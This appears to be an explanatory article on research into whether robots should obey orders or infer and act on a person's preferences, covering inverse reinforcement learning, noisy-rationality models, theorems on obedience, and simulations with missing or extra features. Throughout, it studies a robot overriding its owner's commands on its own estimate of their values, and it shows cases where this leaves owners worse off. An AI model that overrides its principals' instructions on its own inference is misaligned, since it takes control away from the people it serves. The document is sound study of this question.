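# How a robot can infer what a person values from their commands, and when it should simply obey

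## Orders, preferences and features: the background

A robot can use a person's orders in two ways. It can carry out each order as given, or it can treat the order as evidence of what the person wants and take the action that best serves those wants, even if that action differs from the order. Which it should do is a question for both robotics, where engineers build machines that help people using imprecise controls, and AI safety, where researchers study when a machine should defer to human commands. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formulated the question mathematically in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). They proved that inference can do better than obedience when the robot's model of the person is right, and found in simulations that it can do worse when the model lacks something the person cares about.

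Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a desk, with an open laptop in the middle and the owner sitting at one side. The owner, who is on the phone, tells the robot to go straight across, which would take the cup over the keyboard. The owner may intend this, since the laptop may be old and the straight path keeps hot coffee well away from people, or may have forgotten about the laptop. An obedient robot always carries out the order as given, so it takes the cup over the keyboard in either case. An inferring robot uses this order and all the earlier ones to estimate how much the owner cares about the laptop and about spills on people, and then picks a path.

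### Features and reward weights

To make such an estimate, the robot needs a list of features, which are measurable aspects of a situation or action that may matter to a person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulated an arm with a coffee cup and gave it four relevant features: the gripper's horizontal distance from the laptop, its height above the table, its horizontal distance from a person, and how upright the cup stays. They also put an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker on the table, none of which mattered to the simulated person.

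Reward weights, written θ, are numbers saying how much the person cares about each feature. The reward of an action is the weighted sum of its features, R = θ·φ, where φ is the list of feature values. With only two features, distance from the laptop (φ₁) and distance from the person (φ₂), this is R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂. Suppose the arm has two routes, with distances in tens of centimetres:

| Route | φ₁ (laptop) | φ₂ (person) | Reward if θ = (2, 1) | Reward if θ = (0.5, 1) |
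|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Around the laptop | 3 | 2 | 8 | 3.5 |

An owner who cares twice as much about the laptop as about personal distance is much better off with the detour. An owner with the weights (0.5, 1) is slightly better off with the straight path. The detour is better whenever 3θ₁ exceeds 2θ₂.

A weighted sum of features can represent complicated preferences because the designer can make the features as complicated as they like. For example, a feature might equal 1 when the cup comes within 20 centimetres of the laptop and 0 otherwise. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) attributes this point to Ng and Russell, who argued in 2000 that linear rewards keep the computation feasible and that the features can capture any nonlinearity.

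The arrangement depends heavily on the feature set, meaning all the features the robot can represent. If the owner would let the robot carry a cup with a lid over the laptop, but the robot has no feature for lids, no number of orders will teach it that preference. An underspecified feature is a milder problem, in which the robot has the feature but the person's teaching gives too little information to determine its weight. Merker and colleagues give the example of a user who teaches the arm to carry a mug but pays little attention to how close it comes to the human. More teaching, or a well-chosen question, can settle that weight.

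### From orders to weights

People do not always order the best action, so their orders are not fully reliable evidence of their weights, and a robot that learns from orders needs a model of their mistakes. The usual model treats the person as noisily rational, meaning that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × value). Better options are more likely to be chosen, but mistakes happen. The number β, called the rationality, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best option. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes this as the standard model of human decisions, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) credits it to work by Luce in 1959 and by Ziebart and colleagues in 2010.

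For the owner with weights (2, 1), the detour is worth 4 more than the straight path. At β = 0.5, the odds in its favour are exp(0.5 × 4), or about 7.4 to 1, so this owner orders the detour 88% of the time. At β = 0.1, this falls to 60%. The owner with weights (0.5, 1) gains only 0.5 from the straight path, and at β = 0.5 orders it 56% of the time. In this model, then, owners rarely make mistakes that lose a lot of value, but often make ones that lose little. That is a reasonable first guess about people, though it leaves out habits, false beliefs and lapses of attention that occur regardless of the stakes. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that humans are not truly noisily rational.

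Papers define β in opposite directions. Milli and colleagues divide the value by β, so a higher β means a less reliable person, and the β = 2 in their simulations becomes 0.5 in the form used above. Their co-author Hadfield-Menell restated the same model with β as a multiplier in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward weights from observed choices, orders or demonstrations. It reverses ordinary planning, which starts from a reward and looks for the best behaviour. The answer is rarely unique. If a perfectly reliable owner orders the detour, the robot learns that 3θ₁ exceeds 2θ₂, but infinitely many weightings meet that condition. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed for this reason. It also describes a 2004 result by Abbeel and Ng that, with linear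 rewards, a machine can imitate an expert by matching the expert's accumulated feature values, without identifying θ. Imitation is of limited use to a robot meant to correct its owner's mistakes, so such a robot needs more evidence, usually orders given in many different situations.

Robots can also learn what a person values from evidence other than orders. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same exponential formula to demonstrations, comparisons between two motions, corrections and switching a robot off. In each case the person chooses from a set of options, and the robot scores each candidate θ by how probable that θ makes the choice. The designer normally has to supply β, the person's assumed rationality. In small grid-world experiments reported in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), setting β somewhat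 too low appeared to do less harm than setting it too high.

The robot must still settle on one estimate of the weights. Three methods are common, and they can lead to different actions from the same order. Suppose the robot's prior, meaning its probabilities before any order, is 80% for the weights (2, 1) and 20% for (0.5, 1). The owner, with β = 0.5, orders the straight path over the laptop.

Maximum likelihood ignores the prior and picks the weights that make the order most probable. An owner with weights (2, 1) would give this order 12% of the time, and one with weights (0.5, 1) would give it 56% of the time. The estimate is therefore (0.5, 1), and the robot goes straight across, as ordered.

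Maximum a posteriori estimation multiplies each likelihood by the prior and picks the most probable weights. The products are about 0.095 for (2, 1) and 0.112 for (0.5, 1), or 46% and 54% when normalized. The estimate is again (0.5, 1), and the robot obeys. The margin is small enough that, with a prior of 90% to 10%, the same order would leave (2, 1) ahead and the robot would take the detour.

The posterior mean averages the candidates according to their updated probabilities, 46% and 54%. The average is roughly (1.19, 1), under which the detour earns about 5.6 and the straight path 4. The robot disobeys, even though it rates the order as more likely right than wrong, because the owner loses 4 if the robot goes over the laptop by mistake and only 0.5 if it takes an unnecessary detour.

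Averaging over all candidates is called Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and it can take a great deal of computation in complex environments. Hadfield-Menell explains that the algorithm has to work out what the person would have done under each candidate reward, which in the naive version means planning from scratch each time. This is one reason to use the two estimates that need less computation. When β is 1, maximum likelihood is equivalent to maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008.

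### The supervision model

Milli and colleagues describe the relation between owner and robot as a repeated exchange. At each step the person orders an action. The robot observes the situation and the order, and then carries out whichever action it chooses. The model rests on four assumptions:

- The person and the robot share one reward, so the robot has no aims of its own.
- The person knows the weights θ and the robot does not.
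- The robot can learn about θ through the person's orders.
- The person may order something other than the best action.

The formal name is a supervision POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard mathematical description of an agent that must act while part of the situation is hidden from it. Here the hidden part is θ, which never changes. The person's order depends only on the current situation and θ, but the robot can use the whole history of situations and orders. An order has no physical effect by itself; Hadfield-Menell calls the person's actions "purely informative".

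In this model, an obedient robot carries out the order. An inferring robot estimates θ and takes the action that is best under that estimate. The newest order is part of the evidence for the estimate, and the robot gives it as much weight as the model of the person warrants.

For most of their analysis, Milli and colleagues simplify further by making the rounds independent, so the next situation depends neither on the present one nor on what the robot does. The value of an action is therefore its immediate reward, θ·φ. This makes the mathematics tractable and removes the dilemma between exploring and exploiting, since the robot never has a reason to accept a worse action now to gain knowledge or a better position later. It also means that actions have no lasting consequences, so a laptop that has coffee spilled into it in one round still works in the next. The simplification suits an arm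 that does many small, separate jobs better than it suits a car, where one turn determines which turns come after it.

In the full model, the robot also cannot ask questions. The owner does not get annoyed when the robot ignores an order, repeat the order more firmly, or choose orders for their teaching value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had addressed the last of these in 2016 with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the person and robot as two players in a game. Some of these omissions make the inferring robot look better, because disobedience loses only that round's reward, whereas a real owner might well stop using the machine.

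Two quantities measure how the robot does. Obedience is the probability that the robot's action is the one ordered. The autonomy advantage, written Δ, is the expected reward of the robot's own choice minus the expected reward of following the order:

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

Both rewards use the person's true weights, not the robot's estimates of them. A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0.

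The coffee arm shows how obedience and the autonomy advantage, Δ, depend on the owner's true weights. Suppose β = 0.5 and the robot takes the detour every time. An owner with weights (2, 1) orders the detour in 88% of rounds, so obedience is 0.88. In the other 12%, the robot overrules a mistaken order and gains 4, so Δ is about 0.48 per round. An owner with weights (0.5, 1) orders the straight path in 56% of rounds, so obedience drops to 0.44. In those rounds the robot overrules a correct order and loses 0.5, so Δ is about −0.28. The robot behaves identically in both cases, and it can learn which owner it has only from the orders.

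### Earlier systems that looked past the literal order

Software acted on programmers' intent long before robots did. Teitelman's 1969 paper *Toward a Programming Laboratory*, which NATO included in a 1970 conference report, described DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), a package for the programming language LISP. When a user typed PRETTYPRNT, DWIM found the closest match among the functions that user often called, displayed a message that it was treating the word as PRETTYPRINT, and continued.

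Each user could set a "confidence factor" that governed how much DWIM did without permission. Above one level of certainty, it made the correction without asking. Below another, it asked the user and waited for an answer. In between, it printed the planned correction, paused for about a second, and proceeded unless the user objected. Teitelman (1972) explained in *Automated programmering* that DWIM had stricter rules for changing the user's own programs than for correcting typed commands. For programs, it proposed the change and waited for approval, but went ahead if the user didn't respond within a set time. The user could undo any correction.

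Teitelman justified all this by arguing that the command had already failed. The user would have had to step in anyway, so a wrong guess did little damage as long as it was no harder to fix than the original mistake. That argument does not apply to the coffee arm, because the robot can carry out the order "straight across", and replacing it risks spoiling something that would have gone well.

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) deals with orders that a machine can carry out but should not follow naively. In one example, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. In another, a construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint, such as never deleting a file that is not on tape,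 overrides direct orders, so the agent must copy the files to tape first, find another way, or refuse. A "restore" constraint, such as recompressing files after use, yields to an order that conflicts with it.

Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes much like the reward above, but decided against it because it would require too much computation. An agent with constraints can stop at the first acceptable plan, while an agent that maximises utility may have to examine every plan. However, the constraints could not express a trade-off between a small risk to the laptop and a large saving of time. Someone also had to write them by hand, because the agent learned nothing about its owner from the orders it received. Weld and Etzioni also raised the possibility of a machine that stops people from harming themselves, and guessed that users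 would find it "extremely annoying".

The work most closely related to the inferring robot is on assistive teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through noisy controls and the robot acts on an inference about the person's goal. Milli and colleagues cite a 2012 system by Dragan and Srinivasa that arbitrates between the person's input and the robot's prediction of it, and a 2015 system by Javdani and colleagues that, like their own model, treats the goal as the hidden part of a POMDP. Such work assumes that the robot should assist. Milli and colleagues left that question open and compared the assisting robot with one that simply obeys.

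## Proofs about a robot whose model is right

Milli and colleagues began with the case that most favours inference. The robot's feature set contains everything the person cares about, the robot knows the person's β, its prior gives the correct probability of each possible set of weights, and the rounds are independent.

Following an order adds nothing to the autonomy advantage, Δ, so a robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying, no matter how much it has learned about its owner.

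### The posterior mean

Theorem 1 identifies the best possible robot in this setting as the one that acts on the posterior mean. The proof uses the fact that the reward is a weighted sum. Given the history h of situations and orders, the expected reward of an action a is

E[θ·φ(a) | h] = φ(a)·E[θ | h]

The robot can therefore average the weights first and then score each action once. The action with the highest score has the highest expected reward. The ordered action is among those scored, so the robot's choice is at least as good in expectation as the order. Δ is never negative, and it is zero in every round only if the robot's policy is equivalent to obedience.

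This guarantee is an average over all the owners the prior describes, so an individual owner can still lose. In the coffee arm example, with the prior of 80% for (2, 1) and 20% for (0.5, 1), the posterior-mean robot takes the detour in the first round whichever route the owner orders. Compared with a robot that simply obeys, it gains 0.48 for the first kind of owner and loses 0.28 for the second, an average gain of about 0.33 when weighted by the prior. A manufacturer with thousands of customers might be happy with that average, but one customer in five starts out worse off.

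### After many orders

Milli and colleagues proved in Theorem 2 that an inferring robot approaches the maximum possible advantage if its estimate is consistent, meaning that the estimate converges to the true weights as orders accumulate. The maximum advantage is the expected reward of the best action minus the expected reward of the person's orders. The robot takes the best action and gains this full advantage whenever its estimate is right. It may lose something when the estimate is wrong, but the loss is bounded and the probability of a wrong estimate shrinks to zero.

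The robot's obedience also converges, falling to the proportion of orders that are optimal, provided that the robot breaks ties in the person's favour. Once the robot always takes the best action, it carries out an order only when that order is the best action.

The formal assumption is that the probability that the estimate exactly equals θ goes to 1. That is reasonable if the robot chooses from a short list of candidate weights. If the weights can be any real numbers, an estimate usually approaches θ without ever equaling it. The conclusion about Δ still holds, because an action that is best under a slightly wrong estimate can be only slightly worse than the true best action. The loss is at most the error in the weights multiplied by the distance between the two actions' feature values.

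By Theorem 3, always obeying is the best policy if and only if the person is perfectly rational. Suppose the person never makes a mistake. Then all n orders given so far, including the newest, are best under every set of weights that is still possible. The newest order is therefore also best under the average of those weights, so the robot obeys. For the converse, suppose the best robot always obeys, so Δ is always zero. Since Δ approaches the maximum advantage by Theorem 2, that maximum must also be zero, which happens only if the person's orders are optimal. The converse assumes that the prior gives some probability to the true weights and that the person's reliability does not change over time.

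### Speed or spills: an example in three orders

Suppose the arm can do each job quickly or carefully. The owner cares either only about speed or only about not spilling, and the robot's prior is 1/2 for each. The action that suits the owner is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. With β = 1, the owner orders the suitable action with probability e/(1 + e), or 0.731, and the other with probability 0.269.

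The owner's first three orders are careful, careful and fast. An owner who cares only about not spilling would give these orders with probability 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.269, or 0.144, and one who cares only about speed would give them with probability 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.731, or 0.053. The robot's probability that the owner cares only about not spilling is therefore 0.144/(0.144 + 0.053), or 0.731. The careful action has an expected reward of 0.731 and the fast one 0.269, so the robot overrides the third order.

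In this example, the robot in effect takes a majority vote among the orders so far. It obeys the first order because it has no other evidence. It can also obey the second, because two conflicting orders produce a tie. It can first disobey in the third round, when the first two orders agree and the third differs. That happens with probability 0.197, so obedience in round three is about 0.80.

Some of these overrides are mistakes. With probability 0.144, the first two orders were right and the third was wrong, so the robot gains 1 by overriding it. With probability 0.053, the third order was right and the robot loses 1. The advantage is the difference, about 0.09. The maximum advantage is 0.27, which a robot would gain if it already knew what the owner wanted and corrected every wrong order.

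The same calculation for later rounds gives:

| Round | Obedience | Advantage (Δ) | Share of overrides that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | no overrides |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 19% |
| 11 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 8% |
| 21 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 2% |
| Limit | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0% |

Obedience falls much faster than the advantage rises. By round 5, the robot overrides nearly as many orders as it ever will, but it has only a little over half of the possible advantage because it still overrides many orders it should obey. An engineer who tracked only the rate of disobedience would see little change between rounds 5 and 21, although the robot's decisions improve a great deal.

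Milli and colleagues found the same overall pattern in a larger simulation, with 10 actions, 10 features and β = 0.5. Over 100 rounds, a maximum likelihood robot's advantage rose towards its maximum, while the robot's obedience fell from 1 towards the proportion of optimal orders.

### Less reliable people

The robot's maximum advantage is larger when a person's orders are worse, because there is more to correct. But worse orders are noisier evidence of what the person wants, so the robot takes longer to reach that maximum. Milli and colleagues simulated people with β from 1 down to 0.1 for up to 500 rounds. With less reliable people, the robot's advantage ended higher but took longer to get there.

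In the speed-or-spills example, an owner with β = 0.5 orders the suitable action only 62% of the time, so the robot's maximum advantage is 0.38, compared with 0.27 for an owner with β = 1. But in round three, the robot gains only 0.06 for the less reliable owner and 0.09 for the more reliable one. The gain for the less reliable owner does not become the larger of the two until round 23, so a robot that works for someone for only an afternoon may never reach that point.

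The reasoning fails at β = 0, where the owner gives orders at random. The maximum advantage in this example would be 0.5, but the robot never gains any of it because the orders contain no information.

There is also an exception at the other end of the scale, where a little noise can make a person easier to learn from. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) proved in *Human irrationality* that in some two-action problems, a perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about their reward, while a noisily rational person's reveals it completely. Suppose some owners prefer the detour by 1 and others by 4. If they are perfectly rational, they all order the detour every time, and the robot can't tell the two groups apart. With β = 1, the first group orders it 73% of the time and the second 98%, so over a long enough record, the rate of an owner's mistakes shows how strongly they prefer the detour.

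Chan and colleagues also ran simulations in 20 small random environments with 64 candidate rewards. After observing 30 steps, the robot inferred the reward better from a simulated person with β = 10 than from a perfectly rational one, as long as it had the right model of that person. The proof concerns how much the robot could learn from a person's choice probabilities if it knew them exactly, though estimating them may take many observations. The effect probably matters less in the simulations by Milli and colleagues, where each round offers a new random set of actions. The robot can then learn the ratios between the weights even from perfectly reliable orders, and it needs only those ratios to choose the best action.

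### Orders that no weights make best

Theorem 2 gives no reason to prefer one consistent estimate over another, since they all converge to the same result. But they can behave very differently early on, and a designer may want a robot to lean towards obedience while it still knows little. Milli and colleagues therefore asked which estimates lead a robot to follow a person's first order.

An inferring robot never follows an order if no weights make the ordered action best, because no estimate of the weights can lead it to choose that action (Lemma 1). Milli and colleagues call an order "undominated" if at least one possible set of weights makes the ordered action best. In their example, three actions have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Any weights that make the middle action better than one of its neighbours make the other neighbour better still, so the robot never follows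 an order to take the middle action.

This can happen with sensible orders. Suppose the coffee arm's straight path passes 0 centimetres from the laptop and 40 from the owner, its detour passes 30 from the laptop and 20 from the owner, and a third, middle route passes 10 from the laptop and 30 from the owner. The robot assumes that the owner never dislikes distance from either, so both weights are zero or positive. The middle route beats the straight path only if θ₁ is greater than θ₂, and beats the detour only if θ₂ is greater than 2θ₁. With these weights, both can't be true. An owner who asks for the middle route as a compromise will not get it, however often they repeat the order. They may have a good reason, such as wanting to keep at least some distance from both, but a weighted sum of the two distances cannot represent it.

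How often this happens depends on the numbers of features and actions. With 10 random actions and 10 features, as in the main simulations, practically every order is undominated. With 10 actions and a single feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature are undominated, and the robot will refuse orders to take the other eight. Milli and colleagues later used this difference to detect missing features.

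### Maximum likelihood and the first order

Theorem 4 shows that a robot using maximum likelihood follows a noisily rational person's first order whenever that order is undominated. By Lemma 1, no inferring robot follows a dominated order, so the maximum likelihood robot obeys the first order whenever any other inferring robot would.

One technical difficulty is that the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist after one order. Suppose some weights θ make the ordered action best. Doubling θ doubles the gap between this action and the others, which makes a noisily rational person more likely to order it. Each further doubling brings that probability closer to 1 without reaching it, so scaling up the weights always improves the fit.

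Milli and colleagues solve this by capping the length of the vector θ at K. If K is large enough, some permitted weights give the ordered action a probability above one half. The estimate fits at least as well as those weights, so it also gives the order a probability above one half, making it more probable than any alternative. In the noisily rational model, the most probable action also has the highest reward, so the robot carries out the order. K must be larger when the order is only slightly better than the best alternative, even under favourable weights.

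The same argument also applies to later orders. As long as some set of weights makes every order so far the best one in its round, a loose enough cap lets the joint probability of those orders exceed one half, and the robot obeys the newest. A maximum likelihood robot with unrestricted weights and a loose cap therefore starts to disobey only after no set of weights fits all the person's orders. If each round offers two actions and the robot has 10 features, some set of weights will fit practically any 10 orders.

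With two actions per round, estimating the weights is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) describes the classical result that a finite estimate exists exactly when the data overlap, meaning that every nonzero set of weights gets at least one observation right and at least one wrong. So the robot's cap matters while the orders are consistent with each other and can stop mattering once they conflict.

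The other two estimates do not guarantee that the robot obeys the first order. Milli and colleagues left out their counterexamples for lack of space, but the coffee arm example contains one for each estimate. The posterior-mean robot overrode the order to go straight across, and so did the maximum a posteriori robot when the prior was 90% to 10%.

A robot that uses maximum a posteriori estimation can also disobey an order that the posterior-mean robot would follow. Suppose the prior is reversed, with 20% for (2, 1) and 80% for (0.5, 1), and the owner orders the detour. The order changes these probabilities to about 33% and 67%. The most probable weights are still (0.5, 1), which make the straight path slightly better, so the maximum a posteriori robot goes straight across. The posterior mean is about (1, 1), which makes the detour worth 5 and the straight path 4, so the posterior-mean robot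 obeys.

Milli and colleagues describe the maximum likelihood robot as giving people the "benefit of the doubt", and they regard this as a good property for an approximation. But when the prior is accurate, this robot does worse than the posterior-mean robot. In the first round of the original coffee example, the posterior-mean robot gains an average of 0.33 over obedience, and the maximum likelihood robot gains nothing. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much the designer trusts the prior, which in practice is often little more than a guess.

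### When the robot has the wrong β

In Theorem 5, the features are still right and the person is still noisily rational, but the robot has the wrong value of β. This is a realistic mistake. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* describes the usual practice as treating β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of a person's feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that researchers often leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1.

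The maximum likelihood robot is unaffected. In the formula exp(β × θ·φ), β and θ appear only as a product, so the orders provide evidence about the product and nothing else. If the true value is β and the robot assumes β′, its estimate becomes

θ̂′ = (β/β′) θ̂

where θ̂ is the estimate it would have made with the right value. A robot that assumes twice the true reliability ends up with weights half as large. Since every action's reward is then also half as large, the ranking of the actions stays the same and so does the robot's choice. (Hadfield-Menell prints the ratio the other way up when restating the theorem, which makes no difference to the argument.) Milli and colleagues suggest that this may help to explain why maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which sets β to 1, works well in practice.

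The same fact makes it impossible to learn β from ordinary orders, because a reliable person with mild preferences behaves identically to an unreliable person with strong ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that, for human feedback in general, the designer can identify β only with a calibration reward, meaning a task whose reward the designer already knows. Ghosal and colleagues calibrated this way by giving people four known rewards and asking for feedback five times on each.

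The posterior-mean robot does need the right β, because its prior includes information about the size of the weights, and β determines how heavily the orders count against that prior. With the 80% to 20% prior and β = 0.5, the coffee arm overrode the order to go straight across. If the arm assumes β = 2, it assigns almost no probability to an owner with weights (2, 1) making a mistake of size 4. Its belief in those weights is then 0.2% rather than 46%, so it obeys and carries the cup over the laptop.

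Hadfield-Menell adds that a posterior-mean robot is too obedient if it overrates the person's reliability and too disobedient if it underrates it. This is true of the coffee arm's first order but not of every history, because a robot that overrates β also gives more weight to earlier orders. In the speed-or-spills example, suppose the prior is 80% for speed and the orders are again careful, careful and fast. With the correct β of 1, the robot's belief in speed is 60%, and it obeys the third order. If it assumes β = 2, its belief in speed is only 35%, and it disobeys.

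Ghosal and colleagues measured how much a wrong β matters for a robot that acts on the posterior mean. They simulated people in small grid worlds where the reward depended on the colours of the squares, with 1,000 candidate rewards and five pieces of feedback per trial. When the people were very unreliable, a robot that assumed β = 1 did much worse than one that had estimated β from calibration data. In these cases, the robot with the estimated β did about as well as one with the true value. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, and they recommend erring on the low side.

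They say this is because a robot with too high a β becomes overconfident. If a person's choice is worse than the best one by L, the robot's likelihood for the true reward is at most exp(−β′ × L), so one bad mistake can nearly rule out the true reward. In the coffee example, L is 4, and this limit is 0.14 for β′ = 0.5 but 0.0003 for β′ = 2. A robot with too low a β learns slowly, but more orders can correct this.

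Ghosal and colleagues also state that if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward is a maximum likelihood estimate for any assumed β. This cannot be true when the weights are unrestricted, because doubling the true weights makes the same orders more probable. The true weights are still compatible with every order, which is enough to support the practical point that a low β does little harm when the person is reliable.

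Theorem 5 covers only an error in a single, constant β. Suppose the owner gives two "careful" orders while distracted, with β = 0.2, and one "fast" order while attentive, with β = 1. The attentive order should count for more than the other two together, so a robot that starts from equal priors should end up 65% confident that the owner cares about speed. A robot with any constant β counts all three equally and concludes that the owner cares about not spilling. Rescaling β can't fix this, because the error changes how much the orders count relative to each other. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes varying β so that less trustworthy observations count for less.

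Lapses of attention cause a similar problem. The survey describes a model in which people follow the exponential formula 90% of the time and choose completely at random otherwise. Such a person picks the worse of two options at least 5% of the time, however much is at stake, and no value of β reproduces that.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares models of human behaviour more broadly. It proves that the noisily rational model tolerates many kinds of error about the person, while the assumption of perfect rationality tolerates none. But none of the standard models tolerates an error about how the environment responds to actions, or about how much the person discounts future rewards. Neither error can arise in Milli and colleagues' simplified model, because actions in one round do not affect later rounds. A robot whose actions have lasting effects would need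 correct assumptions about both.

### Does the cap undo the robustness to β?

Theorem 4 requires a cap on the size of θ, which is in tension with Theorem 5's reliance on rescaling θ freely. If the cap is K and the robot assumes rationality β′, it is in effect choosing the product β′θ from vectors of length at most β′K. Assuming the wrong β therefore changes the effective cap.

Theorem 5 holds exactly if the orders conflict enough for a finite estimate to exist and that estimate lies within the cap under both the true and the assumed β, because the cap then has no effect. A robot whose assumed β is much too low needs a larger cap, because its estimate is correspondingly larger.

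If some weights fit all the orders, the estimate is exactly at the cap, and the direction of θ can depend on β′. Suppose the coffee arm has received two orders. The first was for a route 10 centimetres farther from the laptop than the alternative and equally far from the owner. The second was for a route 30 centimetres farther from the owner than the alternative and equally far from the laptop. In the units used earlier, the differences in features are (1, 0) and (0, 3). The robot must now choose between another 10 centimetres of distance from the laptop and another 10 from the owner, and its choice depends on which weight is larger.

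For these two orders, the estimated weights are equal when β′K is √2 × ln 2, or about 0.98. The owner's distance gets the larger weight below that value, and the laptop's distance gets it above. With K = 1, a robot that assumes β = 0.5 gives the extra distance to the owner, and a robot that assumes β = 2 gives it to the laptop. Both robots receive the same orders and use maximum likelihood, so a tight cap destroys the robustness.

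A loose cap nearly restores the agreement between robots that assume different values of β. With K = 100, the robot that assumes β = 0.5 weights the laptop 2.87 times as heavily as the owner, and the one that assumes β = 2 weights it 2.97 times as heavily. They would disagree only about a choice that fell between those two ratios.

Both ratios are close to 3, which is the limit as the cap grows. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2003) proved in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* that, in logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, the estimate approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty vanishes. This direction makes the smallest reward gap among the observations as large as possible. *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling* (2023) states the same limit for an explicit cap like K. The maximum-margin direction does not depend on β, so two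 robots that assume different values of β converge on the same choices as the cap is loosened. Milli and colleagues recommend a "very large" cap so that the robot obeys the first order, and such a cap also protects against a wrong β.

A short list of candidate weights restricts the robot more than a loose cap does, because the robot can't rescale its estimate at all. Suppose the coffee arm considers only (2, 1) and (0.5, 1), and the owner has ordered the detour eight times and the straight path twice. If the robot assumes β = 0.5, the weights (2, 1) fit these orders about 12 times better than (0.5, 1), and it takes the detour. If it assumes β = 2, the weights (0.5, 1) fit about 130 times better, and it goes over the laptop. This is because (2, 1) makes the two straight orders mistakes that lose 4 points each, which at β = 2 is far less likely than the eight mistakes of 0.5 points each that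 (0.5, 1) implies. With unrestricted weights, the robot would take the detour under either assumption, because the owner ordered it more often. Engineers who narrow the possible weights to a manageable list, as Ghosal and colleagues did with their 1,000 candidates, therefore can't rely on Theorem 5 even if they use maximum likelihood.

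## Simulations with too few and too many features

None of these theorems covers a robot that leaves out a feature the person cares about when it infers weights. Milli and colleagues studied that case by simulation. They drew each simulated person's ten weights and the feature values of each round's ten actions from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They again set β to 0.5.

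The robot used maximum likelihood, and the number of features it had ranged from 1 to 20. With fewer than 10, it lacked some of the features in the person's reward, and with more than 10, it had all of them plus random numbers that had no effect on the reward.

A robot with missing features obeyed less than one with the right features, and its autonomy advantage, Δ, could be negative, meaning the person would have been better off with an obedient robot. A robot with extra features obeyed more, and its Δ still reached the maximum eventually.

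Hadfield-Menell describes how the effects of missing and extra features change over time. At the first order, extra features make no difference, but missing features already make the robot too disobedient. After 10 steps, both robots do worse than one with the right feature set. The robot with missing features overrules too many orders, and the one with extra features obeys mistaken orders it could have caught. By step 100, the robot with extra features does as well as one with the right set, while the robot with missing features still does worse.

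Extra features do no lasting harm here because the true weights are still among the robot's options. The robot only has to learn that the irrelevant weights are zero. Until it does, the extra features make it more obedient, because a robot with more weights to adjust can explain more orders as correct. With two actions per round, for example, going from 10 features to 20 doubles the number of orders that some set of weights is practically sure to fit. Until the orders conflict, the robot corrects none of them, so it does no better than a robot that simply obeys.

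### Why a short feature list makes a robot refuse orders

Each action can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its feature values. A set of weights is then a direction, and the best action is the point farthest in that direction. A point surrounded by the others, meaning inside their convex hull (the smallest convex shape that contains them), is never the farthest in any direction.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) explain the same geometry for language models in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. These models score every word in their vocabulary with a weighted sum of features and can pick the highest-scoring one. A word whose features lie inside the hull of the other words' features can never come first. If the number of features is at least the number of options minus one, as with nine features and ten actions, every option can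 come first, barring coincidences such as three points on a line.

With one feature, the points lie on a line, and the hull of random normal points is an interval, as *Expected volumes of Gaussian polytopes, external angles, and multiple order statistics* (2017) notes. The robot therefore follows only orders for the two actions at the ends of the interval, even if another action is excellent on the nine features its model lacks. Once it has learned the sign of its one weight, it always chooses the action at the same end, and its obedience falls further.

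The number of actions that can be best grows quickly with the number of features, averaging 5.5 out of ten with two features and 8.2 with three. With five features, the robot can follow almost any first order, even though it still lacks half of the features the person cares about.

Its later choices can still be poor. In this simulation the features are independent, so the missing ones affect the robot's data in the same way as extra noise in the person's choices. The robot still learns the right ratios between the weights it has, and eventually takes whichever action is best on those features alone. The best of ten random normal scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the robot's average reward is 1.54 times the average length of the part of θ that it represents. That length is 0.80 for one weight, 2.13 for five and 3.08 for all ten. The person's own orders earn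 about 3.35, which gives the following long-run advantages:

| Features the robot has (of 10) | Actions that can be best (of 10, on average) | Long-run advantage (Δ) per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2.1 |
| 2 | 5.5 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 8.2 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| 6 | almost 10 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.1 |
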